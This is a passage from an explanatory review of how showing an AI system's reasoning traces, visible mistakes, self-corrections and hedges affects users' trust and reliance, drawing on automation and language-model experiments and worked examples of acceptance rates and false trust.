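# How showing an AI system's mistakes and hesitation in its reasoning affects users' trust

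## What users see, and how trust in it is measured

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, often write intermediate text before they give an answer. Developers have trained recent models to do this at length because the models solve more problems that way, and many products let users read some form of this text. The full text is usually called a reasoning trace, and DeepSeek's R1 model displays all of it. According to *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026), OpenAI, Google and Anthropic display what seems to be a shortened rewrite, called a reasoning summary. The term "reasoning display" covers both, along with any other part of an interface that shows, or purports to show, how a system reached its output.

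Reasoning traces often contain doubts, false starts and mistakes, and the model corrects only some of the mistakes. A user who sees these may trust the system less than one who only received a wrong answer. The user may also learn when to believe the system and when to check it. Engineers and psychologists studied a version of this problem in industrial automation long before language models existed, and researchers have since run experiments on it with language models.

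### One wrong answer, four displays

Suppose a shop charges £45 for a chair, takes 10% off the price of the chairs and adds £30 for delivery. A customer asks an AI assistant what 12 chairs will cost. The chairs come to £540, the discount brings that down to £486, and delivery makes it £516. The assistant gives £513, which is the figure that results from wrongly taking 10% off the delivery charge as well. The customer might see that answer in any of these forms:

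- "The total is £513." Nothing else appears. This is an unexplained failure: a wrong output with no reasoning, no warning and no account of its cause.
- "The total is probably £513, but I am not sure." The display now contains hedges, which is to say wording that marks uncertainty. They give no hint of where the trouble lies.
- "12 × £45 = £540. Delivery makes £570. Less 10%, the total is £513." Here there is an exposed error, a mistake that the customer can see in the displayed reasoning. To catch it they have to read the steps and remember that the discount covers only the chairs.
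- "12 × £45 = £520. Wait, that should be £540. With the discount and delivery, the total is £513." This is a visible self-correction. The assistant replaces its own wrong statement with a better one, and both stay on the screen.

The self-correction is the awkward case because the slip the assistant corrected is unrelated to the error in the total. A customer who takes the correction as a sign of care will accept the wrong total, while one who is put off by the slip will rightly reject it, but for a bad reason.

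The cues also overlap. "Wait" is a common marker of backtracking, a point in a trace where the model questions or abandons an earlier step. Backtracking doesn't always correct an error, since the model may return to where it started or replace a correct step with a wrong one. A trace can also show an error and still end in the right answer. If the assistant had written that 12 × £45 is £550 but still finished on £516, the customer would have a correct answer and a fair reason to doubt it. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 experiments on people who make decisions with AI advice, describes an extension of the standard measures to cases where the advice is right and the explanation is wrong, or the reverse.

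Customers see a hedge or an exposed error before they decide what to do. When the failure is unexplained, they see only "£513" and don't learn that it was wrong until an invoice arrives for £516. So in any experiment that compares the two, it matters a good deal whether and when participants learn that the answer was wrong.

### Trust and reliance

Most of the vocabulary here comes from Lee and See's *Trust in automation* (2004), a review of research on machines such as autopilots and process controllers. They define trust as an attitude, the expectation that an agent, human or machine, will help someone reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and they stand to lose something. A user who rates the assistant six out of seven for dependability is reporting trust. Reliance is behaviour, what the person does with the machine or its output, such as accepting the £513.

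Lee and See use a model from social psychology in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour if circumstances allow. Trust is one step in this sequence, and other factors can affect what follows. An operator may trust an automatic controller but have no time to switch it on, or may be confident enough to do the job by hand. Trust therefore "guides, but does not completely determine, reliance". In *The relationship of trust and dependence*, Patton and Wickens (2024) reviewed studies that measured both trust and dependence and found that the correlation across people was on average "quite low", so people who trust automation more do not necessarily depend on it more. Raees and Papangelis similarly note that users can give high trust ratings to an AI system that advises them merely because it agrees with them. A trust questionnaire alone is therefore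 weak evidence of what users will do when the system gives a wrong answer.

Trust can also be too high. Lee and See define calibration as the match between a person's trust and what the machine can do. Overtrust leads to misuse, as when the crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty failed to notice that a navigation system had malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Distrust leads to disuse, as when operators in some paper mills rejected automated controllers that could have helped them. Lee and See also define resolution as how finely a person's trust tracks differences in capability. Fully calibrated trust must match the machine's capability both overall and case by case. A user might judge a chatbot's overall accuracy correctly and still have no idea which of its answers are wrong.

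A fall in average trust can therefore be good or bad. In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations*, Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe (2025) surveyed 187 users of language models, mostly in Germany and Switzerland, about hallucinations, the plausible but false statements that the models produce. 49% reported no change in their trust, 20% a minor fall and 31% a significant one. Some of the last group lost trust during the survey itself, when they read the sample hallucination. They may have started checking their chatbot's claims more carefully, or they may have stopped using it for things it does well. One, who had often used it to summarise texts, wondered about stopping altogether. Only the second outcome would be a loss, and the percentages don't show how many users fall into each group.

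### Counting right and wrong answers apart

To tell the outcomes apart, a researcher has to know which answers were right and record whether users accepted each one. The acceptance rate on right answers is the share of the system's right answers that users accept, and the acceptance rate on wrong answers is defined the same way. Discrimination is the first rate minus the second. At zero, users accept wrong answers at the same rate as right ones.

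Other authors use different names for these quantities. Palod and colleagues call the two rates "correct judgment" and "misjudgment", while *Beyond AI advice* (2026) uses "hit rate" and "false alarm rate" from signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how well people tell a signal from noise. Many studies report over-reliance (accepting wrong advice) and under-reliance (rejecting right advice).

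Palod and colleagues add false trust, which they use in an experiment on traces, summaries and other explanations. It is the share of accepted answers that are in fact wrong. If *p* is the share of the system's answers that are right, and *R* and *W* are the acceptance rates on right and wrong answers, then

$$\text{correct decisions} = pR + (1-p)(1-W)$$

$$\text{false trust} = \frac{(1-p)W}{pR + (1-p)W}$$

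A decision counts as correct when the user accepts a right answer or rejects a wrong one.

In a hypothetical example, a system gives 100 answers, 80 of them right, and users see these answers through three displays. For simplicity, we assume that trust rises and falls with the number of answers users accept.

| Display | Right answers accepted (of 80) | Wrong answers accepted (of 20) | Discrimination | Correct decisions | False trust |
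|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 72 (90%) | 18 (90%) | 0 points | 74 | 20% |
| B | 64 (80%) | 6 (30%) | 50 points | 78 | 8.6% |
| C | 52 (65%) | 13 (65%) | 0 points | 59 | 20% |

Compared with display A, display B lowers trust but improves users' decisions. Users accept 70 answers instead of 90, rejecting eight more right answers and twelve more wrong ones. Display C lowers trust slightly more than B and makes decisions much worse, because users reject 20 more right answers than with A and only five more wrong ones. A study that measured only average trust would find similar results for B and C.

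When 80% of answers are right, a cue that makes users warier increases the number of correct decisions only if the acceptance rate on wrong answers falls by more than four points for every point lost on right answers. The required ratio is higher for more accurate systems. Even with B, users make two fewer correct decisions than the 80 they would make by accepting everything, though they would then also accept all 20 wrong answers. If accepting a wrong answer does at least 15% more harm than rejecting a right one, B is the better display, and in medicine or law the difference in harm could be far larger.

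Knowing how often a system is right does not replace being able to tell its correct answers from its wrong ones. Someone who knows that the system is right 80% of the time, and so accepts a random 80% of its answers, correctly accepts or rejects only 68 out of every 100 answers on average.

False trust can miss differences in how well users decide. In the table, it is 20% under both A and C, although C leads to 15 fewer correct decisions. Whenever users accept right and wrong answers at the same rate, false trust equals the system's error rate, because the acceptance rate cancels out of the formula. False trust figures from two experiments are therefore comparable only if the systems were equally accurate. Palod and colleagues made half of the AI's answers wrong, so participants who accepted answers at random would have shown false trust of about 50%. False trust can also be low because users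 accept almost nothing. In the table's example, a user who accepts only one of the 100 answers, a right one, has no false trust but makes only 21 correct decisions. Palod and colleagues accordingly report false trust alongside the acceptance rates for right and wrong answers.

An experiment on used cars shows that these measures can diverge with real participants. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) asked 240 people to judge whether a car's asking price was reasonable or too high, with advice from an AI system that was right on 75% of trials. One group saw only the system's verdict. Another also saw separate verdicts based on the photographs and on the technical details, each with an explanation. The second group made more correct decisions (66.9% against 61.8%) because it followed a mostly accurate adviser more often. Following the advice every time would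 have made 75% of its decisions correct. The second group accepted more of the right advice (77.4% against 67.8%) but also more of the wrong advice (64.6% against 56.2%). Discrimination, the gap between these two rates, was therefore similar, at roughly 13 points against 12, and false trust, the share of accepted advice that was wrong, was 21.7% in both groups. Two more groups saw either the separate verdicts or an explanation, but not both. Across all four groups, participants who saw the separate verdicts accepted wrong advice 64.2% of the time, against 58.1% for those who did not. This difference was statistically significant, although a broader test that compared the four groups at once detected none.

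Acceptance rates are also limited because they include decisions that the cue did not affect. A customer who has already worked out that the chairs cost £516 will reject an answer of £513 and accept one of £516, however the reasoning is displayed. For this reason, 20 of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed had participants answer alone first, then see the advice and choose whether to revise. Researchers can then count how often people abandon a wrong answer for right advice, and how often they keep a right answer against wrong advice. Studies that collect only a final decision can't separate these cases from those in which participants already agreed with the advice.

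### The text and the computation behind it

All these measures concern how users respond to a text. They don't test whether the text records how the model got its answer, and often it may not. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) calls a trace faithful when it reflects the intermediate information the model relied on, and distinguishes this from validity, which is whether the reasoning is correct. The three lines of arithmetic that lead to £513 could be a faithful record of a bad calculation, or a plausible account that has little to do with how the model arrived at the number.

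Readers can't always tell from the wording of a model's expressions of doubt whether they affect its answer. Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!*, argue that when a person exclaims "aha", something has changed in their mind, whereas a model that produces the word has only added to the text from which it continues. That may go too far as a claim about whole passages. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, restarted a model many times from successive points in its own trace and counted how often it reached the same final answer. In one geometry problem, two steps in which the model looked for its own mistake read almost alike. One made no difference, while the other uncovered a sign error and raised the chance of reaching the final answer, which was correct, from about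 52% to 94%.

A model can reach a correct answer through an invalid reasoning trace. In *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026) trained small models on artificial school math problems in which a program can check every step. On the hardest problems, which were longer than any in training, 31.6% of the correct answers came with an invalid trace. More than half of those invalid traces had no errors in arithmetic or form and only used the wrong quantities, an error that readers can easily miss. The models were much smaller than commercial ones, so the rate may not apply to products, and the study did not test whether the traces were faithful.

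People seem to have little sense of how the steps in an AI's reasoning trace influence one another. Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, asked participants to identify which step in a trace had influenced a later one. Participants were right 29% of the time, compared with 25% expected from guessing.

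## Explained and unexplained failures in automation research

Some of the earliest experiments on explained errors used a machine that displayed no reasoning. *The role of trust in automation reliance* (Dzindolet, Peterson and colleagues, 2003) describes three studies of how an automated decision aid's reliability, students' trust in it and their reliance on it were related. Students at Cameron University in Oklahoma looked at slides of the terrain at Fort Sill, an army post, and decided with the aid's help whether each slide contained a camouflaged soldier.

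### An aid that makes mistakes

At first the students considered the aid trustworthy and reliable, but after watching it make mistakes, they distrusted even reliable aids. The exception was students who were told why the aid might err. The explanation raised both their trust in the aid and their reliance on it. Later researchers called a similar loss of trust after errors "algorithm aversion".

In this task, an explained failure reduced trust less than an unexplained one. But Dzindolet and colleagues add that the explanation had this effect "even when the trust was unwarranted". Students also relied more on a poor aid when they knew why it might err, so the explanation removed justified distrust.

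The explanation covered why the aid might err in general, not how it had reached its verdict on a particular slide. In a hypothetical case, students might learn that the aid can mistake a shadow for a person. They could use this to excuse the errors they had already seen and go back to trusting the aid on every slide, or they could use it to decide which slides to check, looking harder at those with deep shade. Only the second use would help them tell the aid's right verdicts from its wrong ones. A rise in reliance on aids that didn't deserve it suggests that at least some students were excusing the errors.

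Explaining an aid's mistakes doesn't change how many it makes. A student who has seen the aid fail on one slide in five has the same evidence of its reliability before and after the explanation, so it may not be reasonable to trust it more. However, the students had overreacted by distrusting aids that were reliable, and restoring their trust was a correction in those cases. But an explanation without an error rate can't raise trust only among the people who overreacted.

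A simple calculation shows how much depends on the aid. Let *h* be the share of slides that a person judges correctly alone, *a* the share that the aid judges correctly, and *r* the share on which the person follows the aid. If the person's choice of when to follow has nothing to do with which slides either of them gets right, then

$$\text{share correct} = h + r(a - h)$$

More reliance helps when the aid is more accurate than the person and hurts when it is less accurate. A hypothetical student gets 80% of slides right alone, and an explanation leads them to follow the aid on 70% of slides instead of 40%. If the aid is right 90% of the time, their score rises from 84% to 87%. If it is right 70% of the time, their score falls from 76% to 73%. The student's trust rating might rise by the same amount in both cases.

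Advance warnings seem to work in much the same way. *Building Trust in Highly Automated and Autonomous Vehicles* (2023) notes that reported trust falls after small errors, even those that don't affect a system's overall performance. It also cites evidence that people who already know a system's limitations report largely unchanged trust when it errs, and attributes this to appropriate calibration. That may be right if the warning was accurate and the person took it into account from the start. But steady trust alone isn't evidence of calibration, because someone who excuses every error also has steady trust.

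### Grades lower than expected

In the soldier task, anyone could check whether the aid had made a mistake. Kizilcec (2016), in *How Much Information?*, studied a case in which users had to judge for themselves whether the system had failed them. The idea came from a university class in which some teaching assistants had graded more harshly than others. Students with harsh graders were upset, but they calmed down when the instructor announced a statistical adjustment to make the grades fair. They became upset again when the instructor published the original and adjusted grades side by side.

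Kizilcec recreated these stages in an online course. Learners wrote an essay, graded it themselves and had other learners grade it. An algorithm combined the peers' grades and adjusted them for graders who were too harsh, too lenient or inaccurate. The 103 learners in the analysis were randomly shown one of three versions of the result page. The simplest version gave the grade and said it came from the learner's peers. A more detailed version explained that a statistical procedure had adjusted the grade for the graders' bias and accuracy. The most detailed version added each peer's grade and how the algorithm had adjusted the grades.

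On the same page, learners answered four questions, and Kizilcec averaged their answers into a trust score from 0 to 6. He counted a learner's expectations as violated if the grade they received was more than two points below their own grade for the essay.

| What learners saw | Trust when the grade was about as expected | Trust when the grade was lower than expected |
|---|---|---|
| Grade only (39 learners) | 4.18 | 3.02 |
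| Grade and an explanation of the adjustment (34) | 3.70 | 3.72 |
| Grade, explanation and the individual peer grades (30) | 3.89 | 2.77 |

Among learners who saw only their grade, those who were disappointed rated their trust in the system over a point lower than the rest. The explanation removed that gap, and the individual grades brought it back. Averaged across all learners, the amount of information had no detectable effect on trust, so a study that hadn't asked what grade people expected would have missed these differences.

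Kizilcec concludes that the explanation restored trust among disappointed learners and made no difference to satisfied ones. His averages leave some doubt about the second claim. Between the first two rows, trust rose by 0.70 among disappointed learners and fell by 0.48 among satisfied ones, so both changes helped close the gap. He reports no separate test of either change. The six groups averaged 17 people each, so the fall among satisfied learners could easily be noise, but it is too large to treat as evidence of no effect.

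It is also unclear how much of the rise was in trust itself. One of the four questions was about how well learners understood how their grade was computed, and an explanation might raise that answer without making them more confident in the grade. The other three covered the fairness and accuracy of peer grading and trust in peers to grade fairly. Kizilcec didn't measure what learners did next, such as whether they disputed a grade or took part in peer grading again.

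Some of the learners who were disappointed by their grades had probably overrated their own essays, and if the explanation led them to accept a fair grade, their new trust was well placed. Others may have received a grade that was too low. Kizilcec cites earlier research in which 66% of median peer grades in an online course came within 10% of the instructor's grade, so about a third did not. The adjustment was meant to reduce such errors, but without instructors' grades for these essays, we can't tell which learners were right to be reassured.

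Kizilcec offers two possible reasons why the individual grades undid the benefit. The numbers may have confused learners, who reported understanding the system less well with the fullest version than with the explanation alone. Or the numbers may have drawn attention away from the fairness of the procedure and back to the unwelcome result. A third possibility is that the individual grades gave disappointed learners something specific to object to, such as a high grade from one peer that the algorithm had marked down, which the general explanation could not have shown them.

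The explanation also presented the algorithm as a way to correct for unfair graders, and Kizilcec thinks this framing may have been necessary for the positive response. An equally detailed explanation of a procedure that sounded arbitrary might have had no effect on trust, or reduced it.

### Errors in the working

Kizilcec's explanation of the adjustment contained no mistakes for learners to find, but Aaron Springer and Steve Whittaker, researchers at the University of California, Santa Cruz, built a system that made many. Their E-meter estimated how positive or negative a piece of writing was, using a simple statistical model that gave weights to 600 words and did not account for context. Its estimates differed from writers' own ratings by about 16 points on average, on a scale from 0 to 100.

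The plain version of the E-meter had a gauge that moved as the user typed. The detailed version also coloured each word according to its contribution, from green for positive to red for negative. Both versions used the same model, so they would rate the same text identically. Only the detailed one let users see that the model had, for example, counted "thrilled" as very positive in "I was not thrilled".

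In *Progressive Disclosure* (Springer and Whittaker, 2018), 74 people watched animations of both versions and predicted that the one with coloured words would be slightly more accurate. They then used each version in turn to write about an emotional experience. Afterwards, 37 people preferred each version, and their trust in the two did not differ detectably.

The comments show much more disagreement than the averages. People who preferred the coloured words liked seeing how the meter worked. Particular mistakes had put off several who preferred the plain gauge. One had used the word "isolated" for their most negative thought, saw the meter label it unimportant, and "couldn't get past that". About a quarter of those who chose the plain gauge did so because they thought it assessed the writing as a whole. Neither version could do this, and the coloured words would have made that clear to them.

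In a companion paper, *I had a solid theory before but it's falling apart*, Springer and Whittaker (2018) looked for a pattern in these reactions. They gave each of 41 new participants only one version. Participants rated how positive their own writing was, how positive the meter had judged it to be, and how accurate the meter was. The difference between the first two ratings was the measure of violated expectations.

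Among people with the plain gauge, perceived accuracy fell steeply as the gap between the gauge and the writer's own view grew, with a correlation of −0.90. Among people who saw the coloured words, the correlation was only −0.18, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero. Those who saw the words rated the gauge as more accurate than the others did when it was far from the writer's view, but as less accurate when it agreed with the writer. The question was about accuracy, not trust, and 41 people is a small sample for an effect of this kind. The correlation for the plain gauge may also be somewhat inflated, because the same person supplied every rating in one sitting.

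Interviews with twelve students suggest how each reaction comes about. One student, who had written about a best friend's arrest and seen only the meter, called it inaccurate and untrustworthy. After seeing the coloured words, the student worked out that the phrase "my best friend" had raised the rating, which was still wrong but now made sense. Another student had assumed that the meter took a ratio of positive to negative words. The colours didn't fit that theory, and the student's opinion of the system got worse.

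Users sometimes mistook correct steps for errors. The model treated the word "I" as slightly negative, which baffled several students. Springer and Whittaker cite earlier research linking frequent use of the first person singular to low mood, so the weight was defensible. A display can therefore reduce trust in a system by showing steps that are correct but look odd, and users who object to such steps are no better at spotting the system's failures.

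Springer and Whittaker explain the pattern partly through the rules of conversation. People usually explain themselves when something unexpected has happened, so an explanation given when everything seems fine may make a listener wonder what is wrong. This fits the results, but a simpler account fits them equally well. The coloured words contained visible mistakes, and the people most likely to be surprised by them were those who had no complaint about the gauge.

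That also helps explain an apparent conflict between the two lines of research. Kizilcec found no clear effect of explanation on people whose expectations had been met, whereas extra detail on the E-meter lowered such people's opinion of the system. Kizilcec's explanation described a procedure in general terms, while the E-meter's colours gave users dozens of separate judgements to disagree with, on a subject they knew better than anyone.

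### Excusing an error and revealing one

In these experiments, an explanation tends to raise trust when it excuses an error the user already knows about, as with the student whose friend had been arrested. It tends to lower trust when it reveals an error the user had missed, as with the person whose gauge looked right until the explanation showed that the word "isolated" had not affected the reading. The two effects can average out to near zero, as they did for trust in the two versions of the E-meter.

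Whether either of them helps the user depends on whether the output was right. There are four combinations:

| | The output is wrong | The output is right |
|---|---|---|
| The user already doubts the output | The explanation excuses a real error, and the user may accept a wrong answer | The explanation settles a mistaken doubt, and the user accepts a right answer |
| The user sees nothing wrong with the output | The explanation reveals the error, and the user rejects a wrong answer | The explanation reveals a flaw that didn't affect the result, and the user may reject a right answer |

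A disappointed learner who had overrated their essay belongs in the top right cell, and the explanation helped them. One whose grade was unfair belongs in the top left.

People who used the E-meter could hardly ever be in the top right or bottom left cell, the two in which an explanation helps. They knew how they felt about what they had written, so they could tell whether the gauge was right without the coloured words. In the remaining two cells an explanation does harm, and here it made wrong ratings seem excusable and right ones seem doubtful. Perceived accuracy closely followed the quality of the rating with the plain gauge but barely followed it with the coloured words. If perceived accuracy is a guide to what people would accept, the added detail made users worse at telling right outputs from wrong ones.

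However, the comparison slightly understates the value of the coloured words, which showed users something about the system that a single correct gauge reading couldn't. A model that scores "not thrilled" as positive will make mistakes again, and a user who has noticed this has good reason to expect less of it next time. Someone who saw only a gauge that happened to be right might rate the meter as highly accurate and be poorly prepared to judge its next result. Asking users how accurate the meter was doesn't separate their judgement of one rating from their opinion of the whole system, and the added detail may have made the first worse while improving the second.

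The same problem affects the advice that Springer and Whittaker draw from their results. They suggest that showing how a highly accurate system works may lower people's opinion of its accuracy, because users focus on its few errors, and that doing so for an inaccurate system may raise it. This prediction follows from the data, but designers who applied it to keep users satisfied would hide the workings of good systems and show those of bad ones. Users would then trust the two more equally, when they should trust the good system more. Springer and Whittaker recognize this danger, and say that users' false ideas about an algorithm need to be corrected and that a doctor who uses a decision aid should be led to question it.

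For consumer products they lean towards what they call progressive disclosure, in which users start with a simple display and can ask for detail. The simple display would also hide possible errors at first. That seems harmless when users can recognise a bad result unaided, but it is much riskier when they can't. The customer in the earlier example has no idea that £513 is wrong until the invoice arrives, and so has no reason to ask for the detail that would have revealed the error.

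The timing of an explanation also matters. If an AI assistant explains that it mistakenly took a 10% discount off the delivery charge as well, but only after the customer has accepted the £513 invoice, the customer may forgive the mistake but has already made the decision. The same explanation shown beforehand could have prevented the customer from accepting the wrong total. Experiments in which participants already know about the error when they read the explanation therefore test whether an explanation excuses an error. They are a poor guide to how people use an AI system's reasoning to decide whether to believe its answer.

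### What an agent is doing, why, and what it expects

"More transparency" covers several kinds of information, and the experiments on grades and on the E-meter varied only some of them. A framework from military research separates them more clearly. Jessie Chen and colleagues at the US Army Research Laboratory developed the Situation Awareness-based Agent Transparency model for people who supervise robots and planning software. It builds on an older psychological account of situation awareness, in which people perceive what is around them, understand what it means and project what will happen next. The model sets out what a person needs to know about an automated agent at each of these levels:

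- Level 1 covers what the agent is doing and what it is trying to achieve.
- Level 2 covers why, meaning its reasoning and the constraints it has taken into account.
- Level 3 covers what the agent expects to happen, including how uncertain it is and what could go wrong.

In the chairs example, the assistant at level 1 would say that it is working out a total for 12 chairs with delivery. At level 2, it would show the arithmetic and explain why it took the discount off the whole sum. At level 3, it would predict an invoice of £513 and add that the figure depends on whether the discount covers delivery. The customer would then know, before any failure, where the calculation might be wrong, and could check the terms of the discount and find the mistake.

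The E-meter's colours and Kizilcec's explanation of the grade adjustment both belong mainly to level 2. Neither told people how likely a given result was to be wrong. With level 3 information, the E-meter might have marked ratings as unreliable when they depended on only one or two words. The explanation given to the students looking for soldiers is harder to classify, because it covered what could go wrong, as level 3 information does, but only for the aid in general and not for the slide in front of them.

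The model lists information a supervisor might need, but it doesn't by itself predict that people will make better decisions with more of that information. To test whether they do, researchers have to use an agent that is sometimes wrong and record how people respond to its good and bad advice. In an experiment that Julia Wright, Chen and colleagues published in 2016, participants guided a convoy of three vehicles through a simulated environment while watching for threats and keeping in touch with command. A route-planning agent called RoboLeader suggested route changes, which were right 66% of the time, and participants were supposed to reject the rest. Some participants saw no reasoning, some saw the agent's reasons, and others saw the reasons with further detail.

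Participants who saw the reasons performed better than those who saw none and were less inclined to follow bad suggestions. Unlike the E-meter's users, these participants had limited information about their surroundings and could not see for themselves which suggestions were wrong. They were in the bottom row of the table above, where an explanation can reveal an error that people would otherwise miss. So it seems possible for displayed reasoning to make people more sceptical of an agent when it is wrong and to improve their decisions overall.

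With the further detail, performance fell and the convoy's supervisors went back to accepting bad suggestions more often. Extra information also reversed the trust ratings of Kizilcec's learners, but in the other direction, making disappointed learners more critical of the system. A plausible reason is that the supervisors had other tasks and no time to work through the additional material, so they fell back on accepting what the agent proposed. The learners had only one grade to think about, and they cared about it.

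## Stated uncertainty and its effect on reliance

A system can also use a symbol, a number or a hedge to warn users that a particular result may be wrong. In the chairs example, a hedge might lead the customer to check the total before paying. But if the assistant adds the same hedge to every total, the customer learns only that it makes mistakes, and has no more reason to check this total than any other.

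### Warnings from devices and cars

In an early experiment published in 2011, Brian Lim and Anind Dey varied the certainty of two applications that respond to a user's surroundings, one based on location and the other on sound. Explaining an application's behaviour improved people's impression of it when it was highly certain, but worsened their impression when it behaved appropriately and displayed low certainty.

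A user who thinks less of an application that is only 60% certain, even after it gets one case right, may be judging it fairly. If that certainty is accurate, the application will be wrong in four cases out of ten. Doubting the correct output itself would still be a mistake. Lim and Dey measured understanding and impressions, so their results don't show whether people would have rejected that output.

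Experiments on automated driving have also measured behaviour. *Improving the Driver–Automation Interaction* (Beller, Heesen and Vollrath, 2013) reports a study in which participants used a highly automated driving system while busy with other tasks, and some of them saw a symbol when the automation was uncertain. When the automation failed, drivers with the symbol had a longer time to collision, and so a larger safety margin, than those without it. They also understood the system's fallibility better, yet they trusted the automation more and accepted it more readily. A warning can therefore increase trust while making people readier to step in, perhaps because they feel safer relying on a system that warns them when it is uncertain.

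Other driving experiments found better takeovers. Helldin and colleagues used a finer display, with seven bars showing the level of uncertainty. Their drivers took over faster and could spend longer on tasks unrelated to driving. *Automation Transparency*, a later simulator study, found that drivers adjusted their behaviour to several levels of uncertainty, calibrated their trust better and took over more safely. But its visual display added to their workload and got in the way of other tasks.

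Driving suits such warnings because a driver who sees the symbol can look up and check within a second or two whether anything is wrong. Someone who reads a hedge in a chatbot's answer may need half an hour to check it, or may have no way to.

### How placement affects decisions

Some simple algebra separates the effect of having hedges from the effect of where they are. Let *h*<sub>W</sub> be the share of wrong answers that carry a hedge, *h*<sub>R</sub> the share of right answers that do, and *d* the number of points by which a hedge lowers acceptance. If *d* is the same for right and wrong answers, then

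$$\text{change in discrimination} = (h_W - h_R)\,d$$

Hedging improves users' discrimination between right and wrong answers only to the extent that hedges are more common on wrong answers than on right ones. If a system hedges every answer, or a random half of them, discrimination does not change, however far acceptance falls.

Hedging more often on wrong answers than on right ones doesn't guarantee better decisions overall. Suppose a system gives 100 answers, 80 of them right, and hedges on 12 of the wrong answers and 16 of the right ones. If each hedge lowers acceptance by 25 percentage points, users accept three fewer wrong answers and four fewer right ones. Discrimination, the difference between acceptance rates for right and wrong answers, rises by ten points, but users make one more mistake than they would without the hedges.

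Under these assumptions, hedges increase the number of correct decisions only if more than half of the hedged answers are wrong. As with any cue that makes users warier, this condition is harder to meet when the system is more accurate. The required share is lower when accepting a wrong answer does more harm than rejecting a right one. If it does three times as much harm, hedges are worthwhile if more than a quarter of the hedged answers are wrong.

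### Hedges placed at random

*I'm Not Sure, But* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment on hedges that carried no information about whether an answer was correct. In the study, 404 participants in the United States answered eight yes-or-no medical questions that most lay people could not answer from memory. Most participants saw answers from a fictional search assistant, which the researchers had based on real output from Microsoft's Copilot. Half of its answers were wrong. In two groups, a randomly chosen half of the answers opened with a hedge. One group saw first-person hedges such as "I'm not sure, but it seems to me", and the other saw impersonal ones such as "It's not clear, but it seems like". Everyone could follow links and search the web.

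| | No hedges | First-person hedges | Impersonal hedges | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final answer matched the AI's | 80.9% | 74.8%* | 77.6% | 58.4%* |
| Confidence in the AI's answers (1 to 5) | 3.95 | 3.66* | 3.80 | |
| Belief that the AI was trustworthy (1 to 5) | 3.90 | 3.86 | 4.00 | |
| Willingness to use the AI (1 to 5) | 3.25 | 2.91* | 3.36 | |
| Correct final answers | 63.9% | 72.8%* | 67.9% | 74.2%* |

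An asterisk marks a statistically significant difference from the group without hedges. First-person hedges reduced agreement and willingness to use the system, and they raised accuracy by about nine points. Impersonal hedges also reduced agreement and raised accuracy, but by less, and neither change was significant. People's beliefs about the system's trustworthiness hardly differed between groups, so researchers using only this trust scale would have concluded that hedges have no effect.

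The table does not prove that first-person hedges work and impersonal ones don't. When Kim and colleagues compared the two groups directly, the only measure in the table that differed significantly was willingness to use the system. In within-group comparisons, the impersonal hedge had the larger effect on the answer that carried it, lowering agreement from 84.7% to 70.9%. The first-person hedge lowered agreement from 79.5% to 73.4%, which was not a significant change.

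Participants' comments suggest a possible reason. In the first-person group, 20.7% attributed the hedges to limitations of the system, compared with 7.4% in the impersonal group, whose members more often blamed conflicting sources or a hard question. A person who blames the system rather than the question has grounds to doubt all its answers, not just the hedged one.

Since the researchers placed the hedges at random, the formula above predicts no change in discrimination. An exploratory analysis suggests there was a small one:

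| | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-person group, no hedge on the answer | 92.2% | 56.4% | 35.8 points |
| First-person group, hedge on the answer | 89.2% | 48.0% | 41.2 points |
| Impersonal group, no hedge on the answer | 94.8% | 67.2% | 27.6 points |
| Impersonal group, hedge on the answer | 83.1% | 52.0% | 31.1 points |

This is probably because participants could look things up. After a first-person hedge, the share who reported doing their own web search rose from 23.0% to 34.1%, and the share who said they had based their answer on the AI's fell from 73.2% to 57.4%. A search is more likely to overturn a wrong answer than a right one, so even a badly placed hedge can help if it leads people to a better source.

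How much hedges help depends on the system's accuracy. Half the answers in this experiment were wrong, so participants lost little by agreeing with the system less often. Those who never saw the AI's answers did best, and 92.9% of them searched the web, compared with 19.1% of those who saw the answers without hedges. If people reacted to hedges the same way with a more accurate system, randomly placed first-person hedges would reduce the number of correct decisions once the system was right more than about 74% of the time. Impersonal hedges would do so above about 57%. Real users would probably react differently to a more accurate system, but the calculation shows why the gain in this experiment may not carry over.

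### Wording matched to the model's confidence

A developer would choose which answers to hedge rather than hedge at random. The obvious method is to use the model's own confidence, an internal estimate of how likely its answer is to be right, and add doubtful wording when that confidence is low. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) tested this approach with multiple-choice and short-answer questions in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*.

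Steyvers and colleagues describe two gaps between people and models. The calibration gap is the difference between what a model knows and what people think it knows. An announcement from UC Irvine (2025) defines the discrimination gap in terms of how well humans and models can tell correct answers from incorrect ones. People in the experiments overestimated the accuracy of the models' answers, especially when the explanations were longer. Both gaps narrowed when the researchers changed the wording of the explanations to match the model's confidence.

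Adding reasoning to an answer makes it longer, and the extra text may raise users' confidence at the same time as a hedge lowers it. If a model is equally confident in every answer, wording that matches its confidence won't help users pick out the wrong ones, even if that confidence is accurate on average.

### Accurate and inaccurate hedges in a puzzle

An experiment in *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026) shows most clearly what happens when a model's confidence is unreliable. It used recordings of a puzzle in which a human Helper and an AI Worker rebuild a pattern of four pieces. The Helper can see the pattern, but only the Worker can see the 24 pieces to choose from, many of which look alike. The Helper might ask for the pink spiral when the Worker has two. In the recordings, the Worker was OpenAI's GPT-4.1, and it often repeated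 the Helper's vague description as confirmation, with no sign of doubt.

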